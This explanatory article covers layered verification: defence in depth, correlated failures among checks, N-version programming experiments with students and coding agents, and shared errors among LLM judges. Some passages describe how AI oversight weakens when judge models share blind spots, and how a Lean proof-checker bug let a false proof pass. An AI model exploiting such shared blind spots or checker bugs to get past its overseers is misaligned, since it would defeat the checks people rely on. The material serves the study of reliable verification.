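# Layered verification: combining neural, rule-based, formal, human and market checks that fail in different ways

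## Checks, layers and the argument for combining them

Layered verification means putting one output, claim or system through several kinds of check, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Safety engineers call the wider idea defence in depth. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a standard example from nuclear power. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if the plant leaves those bounds anyway. Software teams now layer checks on AI output in much the same way. Microsoft (2026) has sketched such a set of checks for AI-produced descriptions of existing code. A script confirms that everything the description mentions exists in the code, an AI model checks the description against the documentation standard, and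 a domain expert confirms or corrects the business rules for one module.

Here, a check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, a claim or a system, and a layer is one check within a combination of several. A check can fail by accepting something faulty (a miss) or rejecting something sound (a false rejection). Bloomfield and Rushby describe a false rejection in a self-driving car. The main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency backup detects an unknown obstruction and brakes hard.

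A check can miss faults at random or systematically. A tired proofreader may overlook one typing error in twenty, and a different one each time. A simple spell-checker will accept "form" where the writer meant "from" on every run, so running it again won't catch the error. A class of faults that a check always or nearly always misses is called a blind spot.

The joint miss rate is the probability that every layer misses the same randomly chosen fault. A combination rule turns the layers' verdicts into a single decision. If the rule lets any single layer reject, the joint miss rate is the probability that a fault gets through. Under a majority vote, a fault can get through even if one layer found it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes an asymmetric rule for systems in which one large language model reviews the work of another. A mechanical check can veto what the reviewing model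 approved, but that model can never overturn a mechanical rejection. Adding a layer with a veto cannot raise the joint miss rate, but it adds its own false rejections.

### Five kinds of check

In a neural check, a trained model judges the output, usually a language model that reads it against written criteria. Neural checks are good at judging meaning, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* treats them as the only option for doing so at scale, though it also documents how they fail. A rule-based check, such as a compiler, a test suite or a linter (a program that scans code for known bad habits), applies fixed tests and patterns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends these checks wherever they exist, because persuasive wording can't turn a failed test into a pass. A formal check is a proof, verified step by step by a machine, that the thing meets a specification, the written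 statement of what it must do. In Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, a kernel of a few thousand lines verifies the proof. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that this means nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

In a human check, a person reviews the work and compares it with what they know of its purpose. Because people are slow and expensive, *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) proposes using automatic solvers to test a whole collection for consistency and having people judge the correctness of only a small sample. In a market check, people stake money on the answer. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas bet $256 on a conjecture about errors in Lean. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes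 a larger system based on collateral, in which anyone may challenge a result and whoever submits or defends a wrong one loses money.

### Redundancy and diversity

An accountant who has added up a long column of figures can check the total by adding them again in the same way. This is redundancy, the repetition of the same kind of check. It will usually expose a momentary slip, because the same slip seldom happens twice in the same place, but it will not expose a bad habit, such as carrying wrongly whenever a column passes one hundred. A colleague who checks the sum by another method, such as subtracting each figure from the total to see whether zero remains, provides diversity, which means adding a check that tends to miss different faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use the example of a colleague checking a sum to explain why engineers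 build several versions of one program. They add that Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two computers, which then meant people who did calculations.

A spare pump is worth having because two identical pumps wear out at different times, but two identical copies of a program contain the same design fault and fail on the same input. Littlewood (2002), in *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence*, therefore sees no gain in reliability from exact replication of software. Language models fall between these two cases. A model that judges the same output twice may give two different scores, and averaging many runs reduces that variation. If the model is lenient towards its own text, however, averaging will not remove the leniency, because every run shares it.

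Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, distinguish merely keeping two developments apart from a stronger form of diversity, tailored diversity, in which designers know enough about each layer's weaknesses to make the next layer strong in those places. Even tailored layers can share a common cause of failure, a single flaw that makes several checks miss together. If the accountant's column contains a mistyped invoice, for example, the colleague will reach the same wrong total by any method.

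### Slices of cheese

The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, an article for doctors about medical mishaps, Reason (2000) compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese with many holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

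According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the picture took about ten years to reach that form, and the engineer John Wreathall directly influenced it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) points out that earlier diagrams showed causal pathways leading to the accident, and that the 2000 version left them out. Without those pathways, readers can easily suppose that holes line up only by chance, and so that an alignment through many slices is reassuringly rare.

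Reason's text is less comforting than the drawing. It traces many of the holes to "latent conditions", which are decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures that can lie dormant for years and leave lasting weaknesses in the defences. One such decision could open a hole in more than one slice. Unsafe acts by operators can do the same. In the article's example, the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems, so the holes did not line up by coincidence.

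Perneger also surveyed 85 health-care quality and safety professionals who said they knew the model well. When offered several ways to make care safer in the model's terms, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice. Both answers fit the model, but layered verification relies heavily on adding slices, and whether an extra slice is worth adding depends on where its holes are.

### The argument in four premises

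Set out step by step, the case for layering runs as follows.

1. Every check misses something.
2. Different kinds of check miss different things.
3. Joint misses are therefore rare.
4. People can measure that rarity well enough to rely on it.

The easiest of these to grant is that every check misses something, which is true even of formal proof. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which included a few lines that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The lines did not prove it, but exploited a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers have since patched the bug. Proof checking is still useful despite such bugs, but its miss rate is above zero, like that of any other check.

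Inferring that two checks rarely miss the same fault because they miss different things can be a mistake that goes unnoticed. "Different" is a matter of degree. Suppose two checks each miss ten of a hundred faults. If they have no missed faults in common, the joint miss rate is zero, which Littlewood and Strigini call the best effect that diversity could have. If they miss independently, the expected overlap is one fault. If they share nine of the ten, they still miss different things, but the joint miss rate is 9%, barely better than the 10% for one check alone.

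Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, put numbers on what is at stake. Their subject is the set of methods meant to keep AI systems from doing harm, but the arithmetic applies to layers of any sort. A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. Replace it with ten much worse safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and suppose that harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the risk is

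0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 (ten times) = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each safeguard fails exactly when the others do, the risk is 0.1. The ten layers are then no better than any one of them, and ten times worse than the single good safeguard they replaced.

Between these extremes, even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss brings the result much closer to the bad end than one might guess. Suppose that all ten safeguards miss the same one fault in a hundred, and that they miss the other faults independently, with each safeguard still missing one fault in ten overall. The joint miss rate is then almost exactly 0.01, a hundred million times what it would be if all misses were independent. An eleventh safeguard that misses the same faults would make almost no difference. This is why Dung and Mai would often prioritise research on a technique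 that fails more often over a more dependable one that fails together with the rest.

Real checks rarely fail independently, even when they are carefully designed, so the reliability of a stack has to be measured. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it can be, at least where the stakes are high. They see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, though they allow that modest confidence is possible. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that work with data, lists as a key open question whether the layers around such agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

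### A library that unpacks files

The premises are easier to test with an example in which an AI system has written a library that unpacks compressed files. The library might contain any of five faults: a memory overrun in its code, wrong output on a rare input, unlimited memory use that no specification forbids, a specification that misreads the file format, or a bug in the runtime (the software the library runs on).

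A real case closely resembles this example. De Moura reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, converted the widely used compression library zlib from C into Lean with minimal human guidance. The result passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing and decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger kirancodes later had another Claude agent attack the new library. Kirancodes first removed the theorems so that the agent would not know the code came with proofs. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes.

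In a memory overrun, code reads or writes past the end of the space it has set aside, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control. James (2026), in *zlib security audit by 7asecurity*, reported that the auditors found an overflow in the original C library, in an old function for writing formatted text, and rated it high in severity.

Wrong output on a rare input is harder to detect, because a test reveals it only by using that input. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) shows how hard a fault can be to reach. An AI model found bugs in zlib that appear only in states reached when the operating system cannot take data as fast as the program supplies it. Zlib already had a standing fuzzing programme, but its default method of feeding in random inputs does not produce those states.

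Unlimited memory use differs from both, because code with this flaw may still meet its specification. The agent found a case in the part of the Lean library that reads archive files. The header of a 156-byte archive can list the size of its contents as several exabytes. The library requested that much memory without checking the header, and crashed. The crash did not contradict any proof, because no theorem covered that part of the library.

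If the specification describes the file format incorrectly, the code, tests and proof can all agree and still be wrong. Proving the theorem may not expose the error, although de Moura argues that the work of proving forces hidden assumptions into the open. If the compressor and decompressor share the error, decompression will still return the original data, as the theorem requires, but the library cannot open files made by other programs. Zlib's existing tests offer some protection, as long as whoever wrote them did not misread the format in the same way.

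The bug in Lean's runtime was also real. When a program requested an array of nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. The sum overflowed to a small number, so the runtime allocated only about 23 bytes for data that could be far longer. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, so they could not have exposed the bug.

In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the code that the proofs covered, and the two faults it did find were outside that code. This is a good example of two kinds of check missing different things, but it is only one example. A fuzzer that checks for crashes would still have passed a library built on a misread format, because such a library can return the wrong bytes without crashing.

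## What independence means, and why separate work does not secure it

The separate miss rates of several checks only limit what their joint miss rate, the share of faults that all of them miss, can be. Suppose a code reviewer misses 20% of the faults in a program, a test suite 30% and a fuzzer 40%. The joint miss rate can then be anything from zero to 20%. Multiplying the three rates gives 2.4%, but the rates alone don't justify choosing that value.

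For n checks with miss rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the joint miss rate lies between

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.

The upper limit holds because a fault that escapes every check must escape the best one. The lower limit comes from adding up catches. A check that misses 70% of faults catches 30%, and one that misses 60% catches 40%. Together they catch at most 70%, even if they never catch the same fault, so at least 30% escape both. With better checks the lower limit is usually zero. If every layer has a veto, separate miss rates therefore guarantee only that the stack misses no more faults than its best layer would alone.

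### Independence for one fault and for a random fault

People who multiply miss rates assume that the checks are independent, which can mean two things. Two checks are unconditionally independent if the probability that both miss a randomly chosen fault is the product of their miss rates. They are conditionally independent if the same rule holds for any given fault. Two reviewers who never communicate are close to conditionally independent, because whether one spots a given fault does not affect whether the other does.

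They may still be far from unconditional independence. Suppose half the faults in a program are easy, so that any reviewer misses them one time in ten, and the other half are hard, so that any reviewer misses them nine times in ten. Each reviewer misses 50% of faults overall, and multiplying gives 25% for the pair. The correct figure is

½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.9² = 0.41.

If one reviewer misses a fault, it is probably hard to find, so a second reviewer will probably miss it too, even if the two have never communicated.

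The difficulty function makes this idea precise by giving the probability that one kind of check will miss each fault. The outcome depends partly on chance, such as which reviewer gets the job or which inputs a fuzzer generates. If someone ran a fuzzing campaign many times with fresh random inputs, the difficulty of a fault would be the share of campaigns that failed to reveal it. For a fuzzer that watches only for crashes, a memory overrun might have a low difficulty, but a misread file format that never causes a crash has a difficulty of 1 and is in the fuzzer's blind spot.

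### Why isolated teams fail together

The difficulty function comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. The versions check one another, but several may fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a probability model of these coincident errors in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their model, as Littlewood and colleagues explain in their 2001 review, treats writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs a team might have produced. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x.

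Two teams that work in perfect isolation make two separate draws, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

probability that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. E[θ]² is the answer that comes from multiplying. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Isolated teams should therefore expect their programs to fail together more often than multiplication suggests.

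Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with an invented case of five possible inputs. Every program correctly handles one input, which makes up 99% of use. On the other four, the probability that a newly written program fails ranges from 10% to 70%. A single program then fails 0.58% of the time. Squaring that gives 0.0034% for two programs failing together, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. The pair is still better than one program, but not by much. Almost any reliable program is similar in that it works on nearly every input, and its remaining failures are concentrated in a few awkward inputs where other programs are likely to fail too.

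In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, and what is hard under one may be easy under another. The probability of failing together can then be lower than the product of the separate failure rates. They calculated a positive correlation from one experiment and a negative one from another. The 2001 review calls the second case rather contrived and sees no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project.

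### From programs to checks

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to different checks on a single program. Let p(i) be the probability that a randomly chosen fault is fault i, and let a(i) and b(i) be the difficulty of detecting fault i with checks of kind A and kind B, respectively. The joint miss rate follows in four steps.

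1. The miss rate of one A check is the average difficulty, E[a] = Σ p(i) a(i), where the sum runs over all possible faults. The miss rate of one B check is E[b] = Σ p(i) b(i).
2. If the checks are conditionally independent, both miss fault i with probability a(i) × b(i).
3. Averaging over the faults gives a joint miss rate of Σ p(i) a(i) b(i), or E[ab].
4. The covariance of a and b is, by definition, Cov(a, b) = E[ab] − E[a]E[b]. Rearranging gives

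joint miss rate = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the covariance is zero.

If A runs twice, a replaces b. The covariance of a with itself is its variance, so the joint miss rate becomes E[a]² + Var(a). Two runs of A therefore miss faults at least as often as independence predicts, and more often whenever some faults are harder for A than others. A linter always gives the same verdict on the same code, so each difficulty is either 0 or 1. The joint miss rate, E[a²], then equals E[a], and the second run catches nothing new.

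Two different kinds of check can together miss fewer faults than independence predicts. In the earlier example, each reviewer missed 10% of the faults in one half and 90% in the other. If a reviewer works with a tester who has the opposite strengths, together they miss 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the faults in each half. The tester alone misses 50% of all faults, as a second reviewer would, but two reviewers together would miss 41%.

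Negative covariance does not settle whether to mix or repeat, because a different check may also be a worse one. Littlewood and colleagues answer this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result according to which

E[ab] ≤ √(E[a²] × E[b²]).

If two A checks together miss as much as two B checks together, then E[a²] = E[b²], and the right-hand side equals that common value. One check of each kind is then at least as good as two of either, and strictly better unless the difficulty functions are identical. This holds even if the covariance is positive. The authors call the equality E[a²] = E[b²] indifference, meaning that the analyst has no preference between the two kinds of check. They suggest adjusting effort to achieve it, for example by having testers run more cases until testing is as effective as code review.

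Even when two checks have equal miss rates, combining them can leave more faults than repeating one of them. Suppose half the faults are of one type and half of another. Check A misses 40% of the first type and 60% of the second, while check B catches all of the first and none of the second. Each misses 50% overall. Two A checks leave 26% of faults, one of each leaves 30%, and two B checks leave 50%. Repeating A works best here because its miss rate is fairly even across the two types, whereas B misses every fault of the second type and A catches only 40% of those.

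### Checkers and testers of railway signals

Littlewood and colleagues tried their model on data from an earlier experiment by psychologists. Fieldwork at firms that write railway-signalling software had suggested that people who read the code find different faults from people who test what it does. But the firms varied in the difficulty of their work and the skill of their staff, and they did not keep the two methods apart, so the psychologists ran a laboratory version. They recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code and half to test it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each examined two simulated signalling programs, both seeded with eight faults taken from the fieldwork.

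The share of checkers who missed a fault is an estimate of how hard it is to find by code checking, and the share who missed it in testing is the same estimate for testing. Littlewood and colleagues used these shares to calculate how many faults various combinations of these methods would leave undetected.

| Expected share of faults left | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
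| One test | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, from the data | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two code checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |

In Program 2 the checkers and testers had clearly different strengths. One fault escaped 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, and another escaped 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. The covariance was −0.038, so a checker and a tester together would leave fewer faults than independence predicts. In Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.004, but combining the two methods still beat repeating one. This held even though the analyst would not have been indifferent between the methods, since code checking was better in both programs.

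These figures are calculated from the two groups' results, because nobody paired a checker with a tester. The calculation assumes conditional independence, which is more plausible in a laboratory than in an office where colleagues talk. The covariances are also rough estimates because each program had only eight faults, and the one for Program 1 is hardly distinguishable from zero.

Part of the difference between the groups came from one type of fault. Four of the sixteen faults involved labels that encode the routes trains may take over the track. Checkers missed these 70% of the time and testers 29%. On the other twelve faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. Littlewood and colleagues used these averages to predict results for a new program in which half the faults involve routes. Two tests would leave 19.2% of the faults undetected, slightly fewer than the 19.4% left by one check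 of each kind, even though the covariance is negative.

That example is weaker than it looks because it uses an average for a whole class, which hides how much difficulty varies within the class. As the authors acknowledge, this makes repetition look better than it is. With the figures for individual faults, two tests would leave about 23%, and the mixed pair does better after all.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

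Eckhardt and Lee proved that isolated teams should expect some dependence, but the amount depends on real programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depended on fifteen conditions, many of them geometrical, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

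The students wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program had a different set of tests, so that the entry test would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that they had good reason to trust. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values differed.

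Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 inputs with multiple failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, too large a gap for chance to be a serious explanation.

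About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees or the angle at an end point is zero, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. The two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision they can differ in borderline cases.

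The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so having taken the same class does not explain the overlap. Experience did not offer much protection either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that also appeared in other programs.

Majority voting still helped. Littlewood and colleagues note in the 2001 review that, on average, all possible groups of three from the 27 programs had a failure rate about ten times lower than single programs. But they add that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so anyone building a real system would still have to measure the group they had chosen.

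### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, strongly criticized the Knight and Leveson experiment, as did three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson (1990) quoted their objections and answered them in turn in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed poor working methods. Avizienis described a "casual programming process" carried out by "classroom programmers", and Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement and that the students had already tested their own work. Their average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been deliberately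 hard. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that make programs fail together.

Avizienis and Lyu also argued that the task was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification ran to six pages, compared with 64 in a later UCLA experiment that used six programming languages. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.

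The UCLA team had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting their programs, and they presented this as a contrary result. Knight and Leveson replied that it concerns faults rather than failures. Two unrelated mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA team had not tested statistically whether failures were independent. This is their best answer to the UCLA claim, and it matters for any stack of checks. Two reviewers may overlook the same fault for different reasons, so joint misses are not necessarily rare just because the reviewers' weaknesses differ.

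Joseph pointed out that Knight and Leveson counted a group of three as failing if two of its programs failed, even if they gave different wrong answers, in which case no wrong answer would win the vote. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is right for a program that must keep an aircraft flying. In verification, however, a disagreement is useful because it shows that at least one answer is wrong. The number of coincident failures is therefore an upper limit on the number of errors that a comparison of the programs would miss.

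The result has held up. A NASA-led group that included Kelly analysed 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson claimed only to have rejected independence for the one problem they studied, and wrote that their result did not show that N-version programming does not work. Both studies used university programmers, so neither can show how strongly failures coincide in professional software.

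### Would stricter isolation help?

Eckhardt and Lee's model already assumes that teams work in perfect isolation, so the stricter separation rules that critics wanted could not by themselves remove the dependence it predicts. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that the model also covers shared education. Two programmers who learned from the same textbook may have the same blind spot without ever meeting, and the model represents this as an input that is difficult for both.

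Salako and Strigini then ask what happens when the teams are not fully isolated. Both teams may, for example, receive the same correction to the specification or use the same test cases. Because of these shared influences, their failures may no longer be conditionally independent given the input, and the joint failure rate then includes another covariance. E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b) may therefore underestimate how often two checks miss the same fault. If a reviewer and a tester rely on the same mistaken note about what the program should do, they may miss the same fault more often than the fault's difficulty for each of them would suggest.

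Contact between teams can also make a pair of programs more reliable. A correction sent to both teams may make their remaining errors more alike, but it can remove enough errors from each program to outweigh this. A manager might also tell the teams to use different algorithms, deliberately making their choices dependent and hoping the programs will then fail on different inputs. Boeing faced this trade-off with its 777 airliner and decided against separately written versions of the software, because isolation would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which helps protect against mistakes in the requirements.

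### Programs written by AI

N-version programming used to be too expensive for most uses because each extra version needed another team. AI models have made extra versions cheap, and two experiments in 2026 tested whether those versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, using coding agents (AI systems that write, run and revise programs) in place of the students. They used five agent systems with 23 models in all, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 programs never failed on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs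 failed independently.

Most of this overlap seems to come from one geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own fault analysis only partly supports this. They found an ambiguity about how to compare angles, which affected some of the Gemini programs, but the circle error is a misunderstanding of geometry.

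Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. This gain came largely from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting did much less to correct the shared mistake. The published figures almost exactly match what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs failed together on the same 419 inputs and hardly any other failures coincided. About 31% of all groups of three would then contain at least two of the 18, and the wrong answer would win the vote in those groups. In the experiment, 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

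Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 contest-style programming problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They chose problems that were neither trivial nor far too hard for AI models and discarded any program that failed three basic tests. They then measured the improvement from majority voting as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

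Groups of three programs achieved 43% of that improvement, and groups of five 44%. Groups of three achieved only 27% when the same model wrote every program, and 44% when the group mixed models. Mixing programming languages helped less, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. Someone who asks one model for three solutions in three different styles therefore gets mostly redundant programs, even if they look different.

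The comparison with independence assumes that every test of a program is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that variation in difficulty alone makes programs fail together, so even models with nothing in common in their training would probably have fallen short of independence. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately, though difficulty can still vary within each category. The gap between same-model and mixed groups is better evidence that a model's own tendencies add to the shared failures. The experiment also left out the largest models of its time. Among the models tested, stronger ones had failure patterns less like those of other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed in similar ways.

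Programs that fail on different inputs may also share a cause. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. For one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Counting patterns of failure would have made these programs look more diverse than they were.

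No combination in the study beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved problems with a reliability of 0.98. Voting groups drawn from GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, the most reliable pairing, reached 0.97. Under a majority vote, two programs that share a mistake can outvote a third that is right. Littlewood and Miller had earlier constructed cases where a more diverse group of three does worse under majority voting than a less diverse one.

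## Neural checks: the errors that different models share

A majority vote among AI-written programs fails when most of the programs contain the same mistake, and a panel of AI judges can fail in the same way. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) used such a panel to check product data at Amazon. Each judge read a product listing and one claimed attribute, and decided whether the listing supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If the title of a laptop stand mentions a silver finish, "colour: silver" is correct, "colour: black" is incorrect, and any claim about weight is unknown.

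A script could find the word "silver", but nobody could write a rule for every way a listing can support a value without naming it, across 792 attributes and four languages. A trained model recognises many paraphrases without such rules. It can also use context, for example to tell whether "steel" describes a pan or its handle. This is still hard for models, and handle material had the highest error rate of any common attribute in the study.

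General knowledge helps a model spot implausible claims, but it can also lead the model to accept plausible ones without evidence. In one example, the judges checked a claim that a wall clock had no alarm against the clock's listing. The claim was probably true, since few wall clocks have alarms, but the listing did not mention alarms, so the right verdict was "unknown". Most of the judges accepted the claim. Adding judges does not help if they all use the same general knowledge in place of evidence.

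### Measuring shared error

One model can check another's answer to a multiple-choice question by answering the same question and rejecting the other's answer if the two differ. When both models are wrong, this check catches the error only if they chose different wrong answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. They used published answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

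Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated solvers would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random. Whatever the reason two models make the same error, using one to check the other won't catch it.

This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Suppose a model and its judge each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent and random, both would be wrong on 4% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so the judge would miss 7% of the model's errors. If instead both were wrong on 10% of questions and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge would approve a wrong answer on 6% of all questions and miss 30% of the model's errors.

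Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both kinds of overlap in one score, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on the right answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and on a wrong one 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If two real models with the same accuracy agree on 85% of questions, their CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.57. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probabilities that each model assigns to all the options, so it also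 accounts for near-ties.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) evaluates a whole panel of judges using a formula from survey research, where people from the same street may give similar answers. The formula estimates how many independent judges would give an average verdict as steady as the panel's.

1. Suppose n judges have equally variable errors, with variance v, and every pair of judges has error correlation r.
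2. The variance of their average error is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
3. For m independent judges, it would be v/m.
4. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When correlations differ from pair to pair, r is their mean. Scarinci and colleagues used 21 judges, made by giving seven models three different prompts each, and measured a mean correlation of 0.36. Their panel was worth

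21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 21 / 8.2 ≈ 2.6 votes.

As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.8.

The formula for effective votes uses only the average overlap between pairs, which does not determine how many faults get past the panel. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of faults, and every pair shares misses on 3% of faults. Each pair then has a correlation of 0.22, and the panel has 2.1 effective votes. If all three judges miss the same 3%, a majority vote misses 3%, and so does a rule that lets any one judge reject. If each pair shares a different 3%, a majority vote misses 9%, but the rule that lets any one judge reject misses none. The number of effective votes is still useful for detecting redundancy.

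### Better models, more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate. Accuracy mattered more than a shared developer on Helm, but a shared developer or architecture made a larger difference than accuracy on the Hugging Face questions.

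These trends may partly reflect flaws in the questions. An accurate model gets few questions wrong, and some of those may have a mistake in the answer key. Two models that both give the true answer would then count as making the same error. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty alone is not responsible but does not rule out faulty answer keys. By contrast, in the coding experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models failed less like the others. Programs can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can, so the trend may not hold for every kind of output.

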